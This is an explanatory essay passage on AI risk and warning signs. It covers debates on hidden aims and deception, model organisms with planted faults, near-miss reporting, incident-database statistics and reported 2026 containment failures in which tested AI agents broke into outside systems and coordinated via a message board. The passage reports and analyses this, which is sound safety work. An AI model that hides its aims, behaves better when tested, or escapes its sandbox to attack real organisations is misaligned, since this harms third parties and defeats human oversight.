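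Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, wrote in reply to the same essay that each new level of AI ability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks work with weaker systems can substantially lower that probability, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He also thinks Yudkowsky lists ways such preparation can fail but rarely engages with the best reasons to expect it to help.

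Christiano also doubts that an AI could conceal its strength for long. Developers train systems to produce impressive results, and that training weeds out any system that holds back. People would therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one could design revolutionary technology. This is a good reason to expect warning of what AI systems can do, but a weaker reason to expect warning of their aims, since a system could work as hard as it can and still hide them. Christiano argues that researchers can study such deception in advance by looking for ways in which training produces systems that merely appear aligned.

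Christiano concedes that ordinary commercial failures may not force companies to solve alignment until it is too late, because they will probably be able to build valuable products without solving it. Customers will complain about a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but not about one that works well and would betray them only if it became much more powerful. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions to handle, but not much harder scientifically.

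### Whether the argument assumes a sudden jump

The first-attempt argument divides AI development into a period when failures are survivable and a period when they are not. Critics object that such a sharp divide makes sense only if AI improves in a sudden leap. Christiano expects AI to get gradually better at improving itself, with no crucial threshold. He also expects it to transform research before any system could decisively overpower humanity. If progress is continuous, as OpenAI also believes, the first dangerous system should closely resemble one that people have already studied.

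Yudkowsky replies that gradual change can still be too fast, and gives the German advance through the Ardennes as an example. The battalions entered one after another, and French commanders had calculated that the crossing would take at least three days and more likely a week, which would have given them time to move troops into position. The Germans got through too quickly for that, and the French could not redesign their defences between one battalion and the next. Gradual change therefore helps only if people can learn and respond faster than the danger grows. Christiano does not assume they can, and thinks AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, and possibly months.

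The mutiny analogy gives a different reason to doubt that gradual progress guarantees a warning. A system's ability could rise smoothly while its behaviour changed abruptly when it judged that it could win. Kokotajlo's argument therefore does not depend on a jump in ability, but it assumes that the system has harmful aims and the patience to hide them.

A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a scenario in which AI improves predictably and then jumps to superintelligence, possibly after developers find a way to generate much better training data. The commenter thought it would then be hard to stop at a system that could do research by itself but was not yet far more capable than people. If so, years of steady progress would be poor evidence that the next step would be small.

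Gradual progress makes it harder to say which attempt is the first. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay offered three candidates: the whole project of handing safety research to AI systems, the first moment when those systems could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence they eventually build. Developers might have time to correct mistakes made early in the handover. But if the systems doing the research were already misaligned, people might unknowingly pass the last point at which they could intervene.

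Some people reject the premise that the worst failures would be irreversible. They hope that if one superintelligence turned against humanity, others would stop it to protect the orderly society they shared, and people could try again. Yudkowsky answers that this arrangement would itself have to work the first time, since the systems might cooperate with one another at humanity's expense. He is right that people would get no second chance if the plan failed, but that doesn't establish how likely it is to succeed.

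## The case for testing and near-miss reporting instead of waiting for accidents

Supporters of deliberate testing think people can learn about the worst AI failures in time, even if those failures would allow no second attempt. They would do this by causing failures on purpose where they can do little harm, and by collecting reports of near misses.

The fullest statement of the approach is *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), which predates modern AI. Morone and Woodhouse asked why nuclear power, toxic chemicals, genetic engineering and pollution of the atmosphere had not yet caused a catastrophe in the United States. They had expected to find that regulators had done badly. They concluded that luck had played a part and that some of the harm might still come, but that regulators had also used several sensible strategies, often without seeing them as a system. Since none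 of the five cases they studied had ended in catastrophe, the book cannot show how much the strategies helped.

### Why some technologies cannot wait for errors

Morone and Woodhouse think complicated decisions require trial and error because nobody can foresee everything at the start, but they give four reasons it works badly for some technologies. A single trial can affect a huge area, even the whole planet, so one mistake may endanger billions of people. The damage may be irreversible or nearly so, as with polluted groundwater, which can take centuries to recover. Evidence of harm can arrive very late, as with the pesticide DDT. There may also be too many hazards to watch. American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals, and regulators lacked the information to decide which to check first.

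AI already has some of these features. A company that updates a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is running one very large trial, and people use general-purpose models in far more ways than developers can examine individually.

Morone and Woodhouse propose changing the conditions until trial and error is safe enough to use. If an error could be catastrophic, regulators should first limit the damage it can do and then let people experiment. If evidence arrives too slowly, people can try several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. Wildavsky also favoured small trials, and Morone and Woodhouse add that someone has to make sure the trials stay small.

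They describe five strategies:

1. Protect against the worst outcome. Early nuclear plants had containment buildings to hold in radioactive material after an accident.
2. Err on the side of caution. Regulators judged those buildings against the worst accident they thought credible, although milder ones were likelier.
3. Test in advance. In the early 1950s engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, so they let it boil in small experimental reactors. The reactors stayed under control, and the industry began designing full-sized ones that worked this way.
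4. Set priorities. A government committee picks a few chemicals each year that most need testing.
5. Learn from experience, and prepare to do so. After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up an institute to collect and circulate reports of reactor incidents.

Regulators who use all five start with strict protection, learn from tests and experience how bad the danger is, then tighten or loosen the protection to match.

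### Recombinant DNA

The regulation of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to this ideal. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg proposed inserting DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee called for a pause on the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and scientists voluntarily observed it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976.

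The guidelines banned six classes of experiment, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. All other experiments needed containment in proportion to their possible hazard, with air locks and equipment to decontaminate the air for the most hazardous. Scientists doing the more dangerous work also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a leak would probably do no harm. They usually used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium.

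For an epidemic to start, an organism would have to escape, establish itself in people and be dangerous. Researchers tested these conditions separately. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion *E. coli* K-12 bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Over two years, researchers repeatedly tested 64 laboratory workers who handled K-12 with only standard precautions, and never found the strain in their stools. To test the last condition, the NIH paid for a "worst-case experiment", in which scientists tried to create a dangerous organism by putting the DNA of a virus into *E. coli*. They gave the altered bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so far less often than the virus itself would have.

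The NIH reduced the containment requirements for E. coli K-12 in 1978 and exempted most K-12 experiments from its guidelines in 1981. By the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any class of experiment.

The results were not entirely reassuring. Some strains of *E. coli* can settle in people who are taking antibiotics, and critics pointed out that the one infection in mice followed a route that had not existed before recombinant DNA. Critics also suspected scientists of playing down the risks to avoid outside regulation. Morone and Woodhouse thought self-interest could not be the whole explanation, because the Atomic Energy Commission, too, funded and regulated its field, yet nuclear experts kept disagreeing in public. AI companies that test their own products invite the same suspicion of playing down risks.

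This case was easier than most because scientists could contain an accident and test each step with real organisms. Nuclear regulators had neither advantage with large reactors. Melting a full-sized reactor on purpose would require a very remote site and would show only one of the many courses a meltdown can take. Engineers have learned a good deal from smaller tests, such as one in Idaho in 1985 in which they deliberately deprived a small reactor of coolant, but these tests leave large uncertainties about the overall risk. For AI, too, the value of deliberate testing depends on how closely a small, contained failure resembles a large one.

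### Causing AI failures on purpose

AI researchers can run their own version of the worst-case experiment. They train a small model to have a particular fault, such as behaving well until a certain phrase appears, and keep it away from anything it could damage. They check whether their usual tests reveal the fault and whether further training removes it. Because they planted the fault, they know what a good test should find, which they do not know for an ordinary model. Researchers call such systems model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies biologists use to study disease. Christiano's hope that people can learn about alignment before the first critical attempt rests partly on experiments like these.

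Planting a fault in a model can prove that a safety method misses it, but gives little evidence of how often the fault would arise by itself. If a method cannot find a planted fault in a small model, developers have good reason not to rely on it for a larger one. Even if it does find the fault, relying on it for the larger model means assuming that model would go wrong in a similar way.

Researchers can also search for failures in a system that nobody has tampered with. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues trained an AI agent against disturbances chosen to make it fail. These disturbances exposed failures that random ones would almost never have produced, and the researchers used those failures to train the agent further.

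Suppose a fault appears in one ordinary run in a million. Ten thousand random tests would have about a 1% chance of exposing it. If a deliberate search makes the fault appear in one test in a thousand, the same number of tests would expose it about ten times. The tester would learn that the fault exists, but not how often users will encounter it, because the tests no longer resemble ordinary use.

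### Near-miss reports

Real use produces situations that testers did not set up, and near-miss reports let people learn from them before anyone is hurt. Kris Shrishak's *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023) criticises catalogues of AI incidents for relying on the news media, which mostly report harm that has already happened. Shrishak, a technology policy researcher, wants AI developers and the organisations that use their systems to have incentives to report near misses, including how they prevented something worse. He recommends copying aviation, where such reports are voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.

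One model for near-miss reporting is NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, which has existed since 1976 and has collected more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, pays for the system and grants limited immunity to people who report. It asked NASA to run the system because people would hesitate to admit mistakes to an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

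In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported. He had flown into restricted airspace because another radio call drowned out the part of a message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". There was no accident to investigate, and radar could have shown where he flew but not what he thought he had heard. According to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), safety analysts combine reports like his with other flight data to find problems such as runway approaches that are becoming riskier.

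The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it can rise either when flying becomes more dangerous or when people become more willing to admit mistakes. Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) passed 100,000 in 2023, and NASA took the surge as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. A large collection of near misses also doesn't necessarily predict disasters, which may have different causes.

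The Linux Foundation's draft *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (August 2026) describes an exchange that would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected, and turn the lessons into tests that others could reuse. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and other companies wrote the draft. Accascina supports the idea but notes that NASA is a public body with no commercial stake in the reports, whereas the companies taking part would be at the centre of the new exchange. He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default.

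A reader of Accascina's article pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray even if the pilot says nothing, but the public may not know about an AI failure until the developer discloses it. A voluntary scheme will produce little information from companies that prefer not to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These changes would drop the aviation model's voluntary reporting but keep some of the protection that makes people willing to be frank.

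### Organisations that rehearse failure

Some organisations, known as high-reliability organisations, run dangerous operations for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy, summarising work by the organisational theorist Karl Weick, list traits they share, including backup systems, a culture of vigilance, continuous training and limited trial and error. Much of the training uses simulators. Pilots and air traffic controllers practise emergencies in them because a real emergency leaves almost no time to think and no room for mistakes.

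An AI company could hold similar drills. Some staff might play the part of a model that has begun copying itself to an outside server, while others have to notice, work out which machines it is using and shut it down. This would test the staff and their equipment rather than the model, and could reveal, for instance, that nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop a job.

Morone and Woodhouse doubt that many technologies can match air traffic control, which is nearly error-free because controllers have almost complete information and only a limited number of things can go wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two schools.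 An inevitable accident matters little in practice if the system will be retired before it happens. But a good safety record makes staff complacent, and they gradually depart from procedures to save time, which can make the accident happen sooner. Drills therefore have to continue through long periods when they seem unnecessary.

### What tests miss and what caution costs

People who expect accidents to come without usable warning object that tests find only the problems testers think to look for. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a serious accident by listing the sequences of faults that could cause one and adding up their probabilities. The estimate can be too low if they overlook a sequence or if safety systems they treat as independent share a weakness. OpenAI has conceded that tests of AI models have much the same limitation.

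Containment is a partial answer, because it can work against causes that nobody has imagined. For example, a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory will die however it escapes. More testers would also help. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many outside researchers keep quiet about flaws they find in AI systems because they lack legal protection, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They propose legal protection for researchers acting in good faith and a centre to pass reports to every company affected. None of these measures fully solves the problem that an AI system might behave better because it is being tested, which the biologists did not face with bacteria.

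Wildavsky's followers worry instead that strict precautions delay the experience that would justify relaxing them. Morone and Woodhouse give the example of nuclear regulators, who shifted their efforts in the mid-1960s from containing meltdowns to preventing them. Research on how a melted core behaves stopped because it no longer seemed necessary. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, some studies suggested that a serious accident would release ten to a thousand times less radioactive material than experts had estimated, but other physicists thought that some accidents might release more. More than a decade of further research might have narrowed that disagreement. Strict regulation also discouraged some companies from suggesting safer designs for new reactors, because they feared that regulators would make them rebuild the old ones.

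The historian David Collingridge described a broader dilemma, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests against later experience. When a technology is new, people know too little about its dangers to control them well. By the time use has revealed the dangers, businesses depend on the technology and resist control. Starting with strict rules and loosening them later avoids this resistance, because companies rarely fight to keep a restriction. But people learn enough about the dangers only if testing continues while the rules are strict, as it did for recombinant DNA. Even then, the NIH lifted its last prohibition almost six years after issuing its first guidelines. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so at the NIH's pace, most of the evidence would be about models that few people still used.

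## How well incident databases measure the rate of AI failures

If developers are learning from failures, their systems should fail less often for the same amount of use. Checking this requires an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use. Public databases provide only the number of incidents, and even that depends on which events journalists cover and on how editors or software decide what counts as a separate event.

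### How the databases collect events

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Volunteers and editors collect news reports and combine those about the same event into one numbered entry. The numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, while an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025).

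The database's entries cover incidents of very different sizes. Scammers targeted two Florida households with AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs, and each household has its own entry. Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and that is also a single entry. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in the winter of 2025–26, and at that rate it made more of them in fifteen minutes than the database has entries.

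Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating clusters of entries as a sign of how often harm occurs. The summer 2026 batch contains many cases from Kosovo because he noticed AI-generated videos around the country's election, then searched local news for earlier ones that the foreign press had ignored. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related groups a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of entries in the AI Incident Database. One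 of the newest was a speech by China's minister of state security warning about the threats AI poses, rather than a failure of any system. The software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event, so a long-running story could appear more than once.

People review the entries in AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis (quoted in Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*).

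MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label existing entries in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and other features. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about a fifth of the tracker's severity scores differed from a human's by one or two points. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Better labels make the entries easier to search and compare, but the tracker does not add incidents that are missing from the database.

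### What news reports leave out

Only 2% of the incidents in MIT's tracker happened before a system's release. Failures may be rarer at that stage because fewer people are using the system, but outsiders also have little chance of seeing them. Li and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive, and often no duty, to publish problems they find while designing and testing a product. The public learned about the failures OpenAI found during limited internal use of a model in 2026 because OpenAI chose to describe them. This gap in reporting matters especially for the no-warning view, because a dangerous system might first misbehave inside the company building it.

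Gradual harms are also missing. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, so neither has an obvious place for a slow decline in students' critical thinking or in artists' incomes. Some failures stay out of the news because the people involved hide them. For example, an employee who uses a chatbot against company rules is unlikely to report its mistakes.

Other incidents probably get too much attention. Li and colleagues suggest that deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people, may be over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand. Of the 499 generative AI incidents they examined from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, 198 involved malicious use. Hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, contributed to 56. In many of the malicious cases, the AI did what its user wanted, so it did not fail in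 an engineer's sense. MIT's tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional. A rise in the total could therefore mean that AI systems are becoming less reliable or more useful to criminals.

Even an accurate report may be of little use to engineers if it doesn't identify the system involved, because they can't correct a fault without knowing which system has it. Booth writes that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a fake video appears on Facebook, for example, journalists can name the platform and the victim but often not the tool that made the video.

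According to Booth, reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Atherton told him that greater media scrutiny explains part of the rise. The OECD tries to allow for this by dividing its incidents by all the AI-related events it finds in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's incident monitor, describes the resulting share as stable, but according to the OECD's website it has fallen. Neither trend is much evidence about safety, because the denominator measures news coverage of AI rather than how much people use it. If a stock-market boom doubled the number of stories about AI companies, the share of incidents would fall by half even if no system had improved.

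### News reports against California's collision records

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news reports can be compared with a record that does not depend on journalists. California requires every company testing autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report collisions within ten days and miles driven each year, with penalties for those that do not comply. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. The research team included Sean McGregor, who has worked on the database since its early days, so they had no obvious reason to be biased against it.

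One study took 75 self-driving incidents from an AI incident database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts with California's collision counts from January 2019 onwards. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions.

The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means the two counts rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation shows that each series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late reporting did not explain the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction, the correlation never rose above 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

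Small numbers explain some of the weakness in the correlation. Suppose, using invented figures, that California averaged ten collisions a month with a standard deviation of five, and that journalists covered a random 7% of them. The coverage would be a fair sample, but the correlation between monthly stories and monthly collisions would still be only about 0.4, because chance would determine whether a particular month had no stories or two. The actual correlation is well below that.

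Abraham and colleagues also tested whether the database could at least show what stage a problem had reached. They borrowed the idea from public health, where officials must often decide whether an outbreak is growing or fading before they have reliable case numbers. Their six phases start with no evidence of a harm, then move through rare occurrence, rapid expansion, and a persistent problem that may or may not be under control, to a rare and controlled one. They applied the same rules to both series and checked how often the phases matched.

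The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months compared, which put those months in the "no evidence" phase, while California had collisions every month. But the phases matched in only about 13 of the other 39 months.

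The average delay between a self-driving incident and its report was 170 days, though a few very late reports may have pulled that average far above the typical delay. Waymo finished rolling out its first software update in response to school-bus passings just 56 days after the first known one. A regulator relying on the database could easily be looking at faults in software that the company has already replaced.

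The clearest example of the AI Incident Database showing a change in the wrong direction is Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The number of collisions Cruise reported to California fell from six to eight a month to almost zero. The database's measure of risk, however, was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but the database still failed to show a very large drop in collisions.

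The comparison has flaws. Abraham and colleagues say it covers 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, so the exact statistics may need correcting. The 75 incidents also include crashes of Teslas under human supervision and events outside California, while the state's reports cover only collisions in California. A closer match between the two sources would probably have raised the agreement, but the database would probably still have been a poor substitute for the state's record because so few collisions reach the news.

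Abraham and colleagues think experts can still learn from the database by reading the reports instead of feeding the counts into a model. They read the reports themselves and identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 as the points at which the overall risk changed. They had California's data available, so this was not a blind test. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, which would mean that the number of incidents depends mainly on the miles driven. Waymo's August 2025 release, which caused its cars to pass stopped school buses, shows that an update can unintentionally make a car worse in one respect.

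### Self-driving cars and human drivers

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage figures to calculate an incident rate. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state between December 2020 and November 2024, and the AI Incident Database has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. Human drivers in the United States have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

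These figures seem to show that self-driving cars are slightly safer than human drivers, but Abraham and colleagues warn that they are not directly comparable. Some of the 39 incidents happened outside California, and some were near misses or software faults that would never appear in a police report about a human driver. Including them makes the self-driving rate too high. A larger problem is that the count includes only incidents that reached the news, which makes the rate too low.

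California's own collision reports give a different result. Before its suspension, Cruise reported six to eight collisions a month, and all the companies together never drove more than 1.05 million miles in a month. Cruise's collisions alone therefore come to at least 5.7 per million miles, even when divided by every company's miles. So the result can reverse depending on which collisions are counted. This rate does not show that the cars were more dangerous than people, because companies must report minor bumps that human drivers would not usually report to the police. A fair comparison would need the same threshold for both, such as crashes that injure someone, on similar roads.

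The trend over time is more encouraging but uncertain. The number of incidents per month stayed roughly flat while companies drove more miles, so the rate fell by about 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over four years. That is a large fall compared with the average of 1.67, but the p-value was 0.274, meaning that if the true rate had not changed, random variation would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. The evidence of improvement is only suggestive, even though self-driving cars have the best exposure data of any kind of AI system in these databases.

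A crash rate would also omit some of the ways robotaxis fail. Atherton's list for the summer of 2026 includes Waymo cars that reportedly obstructed an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, entered closed motorway construction zones, and drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. A company could reduce its collisions while failures like these became more common. News reports are useful here despite their biases, because a single well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure exists, though not how often it happens.

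### Deepfakes and the search for an earlier signal

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure indirectly. They used 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate how available deepfake tools were, they counted the "stars" (similar to bookmarks) that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had given to eight popular programs. They halved the value of each star every 24 months because tools go out of date. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to represent public attention.

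Abraham and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents in each month from these figures and a general time trend, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers. If the actual number was higher, something other than better tools or greater attention was presumably adding to the harm.

The number of incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. The adjusted signal rose above its long-term average earlier, in March 2022, and stayed there for the next 43 months. If a method like this worked reliably, regulators could notice some growing harms many months before the number of cases made them obvious.

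The algorithm might not have found the break in 2022. Abraham and colleagues analysed the whole series up to September 2025, so the algorithm could compare the early months with the later surge. An analyst in March 2022 would have had only a handful of cases. The database averaged 0.7 deepfake incidents a month between October 2021 and December 2022, or about ten in fifteen months. Changing the algorithm's settings also moves the break to February 2022 or September 2021. The finding that deepfake incidents rose from a low level to a lasting higher one is much better supported than the date of the break.

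The proposed explanation for the date is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but their appendix says Roop set off a viral explosion in 2023. That timing fits the surge in the number of incidents better than it fits a change in early 2022.

The adjusted signal depends heavily on the proxy for exposure, in this case GitHub stars. Between February and September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period, yet the adjusted signal fell back almost to its average because stars had increased so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had just grown faster than incidents. Stars measure use poorly, since one person with one program can make thousands of fakes, and many people who star a program may never run it. In any case, the total number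 of fakes matters more to victims than the number per tool.

### Incidents and use from 2023 to 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has made the most ambitious attempt to compare the number of incidents with the amount of use for chatbots and other general-purpose systems. It wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The attempt appears in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report that argues for a larger AI insurance market.

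It built one index of incidents and another of use, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series:

- generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database;
- lawsuits involving generative AI;
- OpenAI's figures on complaints, content removals and reports of suspected child abuse material;
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and similar reports.

The index of use combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts double to balance the consumer figures.

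From 2023, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. After two years, incidents had risen about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. With the unrounded indices (3.77 for incidents and 19.26 for use), the ratio was 19.6% of its 2023 level.

Society had about four times as many recorded AI problems to deal with in 2025 as in 2023, even if each use of AI had become safer.

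The company tested the result by leaving out one series at a time. The 2025 ratio then ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of its 2023 level, so no single series was responsible for the fall. When the company left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. It rose sharply when the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits were both left out, partly because the incident index then contained only the companies' own figures, and they had published little data for 2023.

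These tests cannot detect a bias that affects most of the series. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten failures reached the public record in 2023 but only one in fifty in 2025, because chatbot mistakes had stopped being news. The ratio would fall by 80% even if AI systems failed exactly as often per use as before. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing and outweighs the effect of greater public attention. Cases from that database roughly doubled over the whole two years, while business spending on model access grew 25-fold. News coverage is unlikely to have kept pace with that spending.

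The companies' figures depend partly on detection, because a developer that invests in better detection will find and ban more abusive accounts even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Many of these actions also prevented harm, so they are not incidents in the usual sense. Trout and colleagues argue that counting prevented harm inflates the incident index, so the estimated fall is conservative, whereas changes in detection make the figures less consistent from year to year.

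Only one of the company's comparisons uses incident and usage data from the same provider. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so moderation actions and reports per message fell by about 12.5%. This comparison covers one year, not two, and better detection could be masking a larger improvement. Even so, the fall is much smaller than that of the combined index, which shrinks by more than half in an average year. Some of the difference probably comes from dividing one group's incidents by another group's use. For example, business spending has little to do with how many consumers fall for a deepfake scam.

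Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say that the data, with only three annual points, are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the incident index mixes actual harm, attempted misuse and legal claims. They add that businesses have reasons to conceal failures, and that the ratio does not show how severe the incidents were.

The company also has a commercial interest, and several of the report's other contributors work for insurers. An insurer benefits if customers believe that AI risks are serious enough to need cover but manageable enough to price. The report supports both beliefs by presenting increasingly costly incidents as bad news and a falling incident rate as good news. This does not make the calculation wrong, and the company published its method and its awkward results. Use has probably grown faster than publicly recorded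 incidents, but it is still unknown whether AI systems have become five times safer per use, as an 80% fall would imply.

### Data that would give other AI systems a rate

California's system works better than the others because the same companies must report both collisions and miles driven, under rules that do not change with public interest. An equivalent for chatbots would count harmful answers and total conversations on the same service. For AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, it could count unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission, and the number of tasks attempted. For police face recognition, it could count wrongful arrests and the number of searches.

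Abraham and colleagues recommend that European law require companies to report all types of incident, not only serious ones, with clear triggers and deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the worst cases to 15 days for the mildest. They also want reports to describe the system involved and where people were using it, and they want legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their incident data and work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI. Insurers could then require the incident and usage data needed to calculate a rate as a condition of cover, at least from companies that want insurance.

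A change in the number of reports could still reflect either a change in safety or a change in how hard people look for failures. Developers could separate the two by checking a random sample of ordinary use in the same way each year. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 20 harmful answers, a rate of 2 per 1,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 1.2 and 3.1 per 1,000. If the next year's sample contains only 8 harmful answers, the service has probably improved, even if news reports of failures increased. An outside auditor would need to choose the sample or check the reviewers' judgements, because the developer would benefit from a low figure.

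Sampling works for common failures but would usually miss rare ones, so regulators would still need companies to report every serious event they find. Neither method would work for deepfake programs that people run on their own computers, because no company sees how often people use them.

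## What the 2026 containment failures taught, and how long it took

Between July and October 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models they were testing had entered the computer systems of outside organisations. In these containment failures, a model acted beyond the limits its testers had meant to set. The records of these failures show in more detail than news reports usually do how developers learned from them, because the developers kept transcripts of what the models did, and OpenAI and Anthropic published dates for most of the steps from failure to correction.

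Most of the tests measured how well a model can attack computers. Testers ask the model to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that normally has no connection to outside networks. For these tests, developers switch off many of the safeguards used in their public products to see what the model could do without them.

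### The incidents

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In a technical report the following month, OpenAI said the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, did some of it.

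The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation organisation METR carried out with the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had made contact through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Other agents read the board, described the activity in their reasoning as unethical, and left.

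OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, in six of the 141,006 test runs the company had reviewed:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
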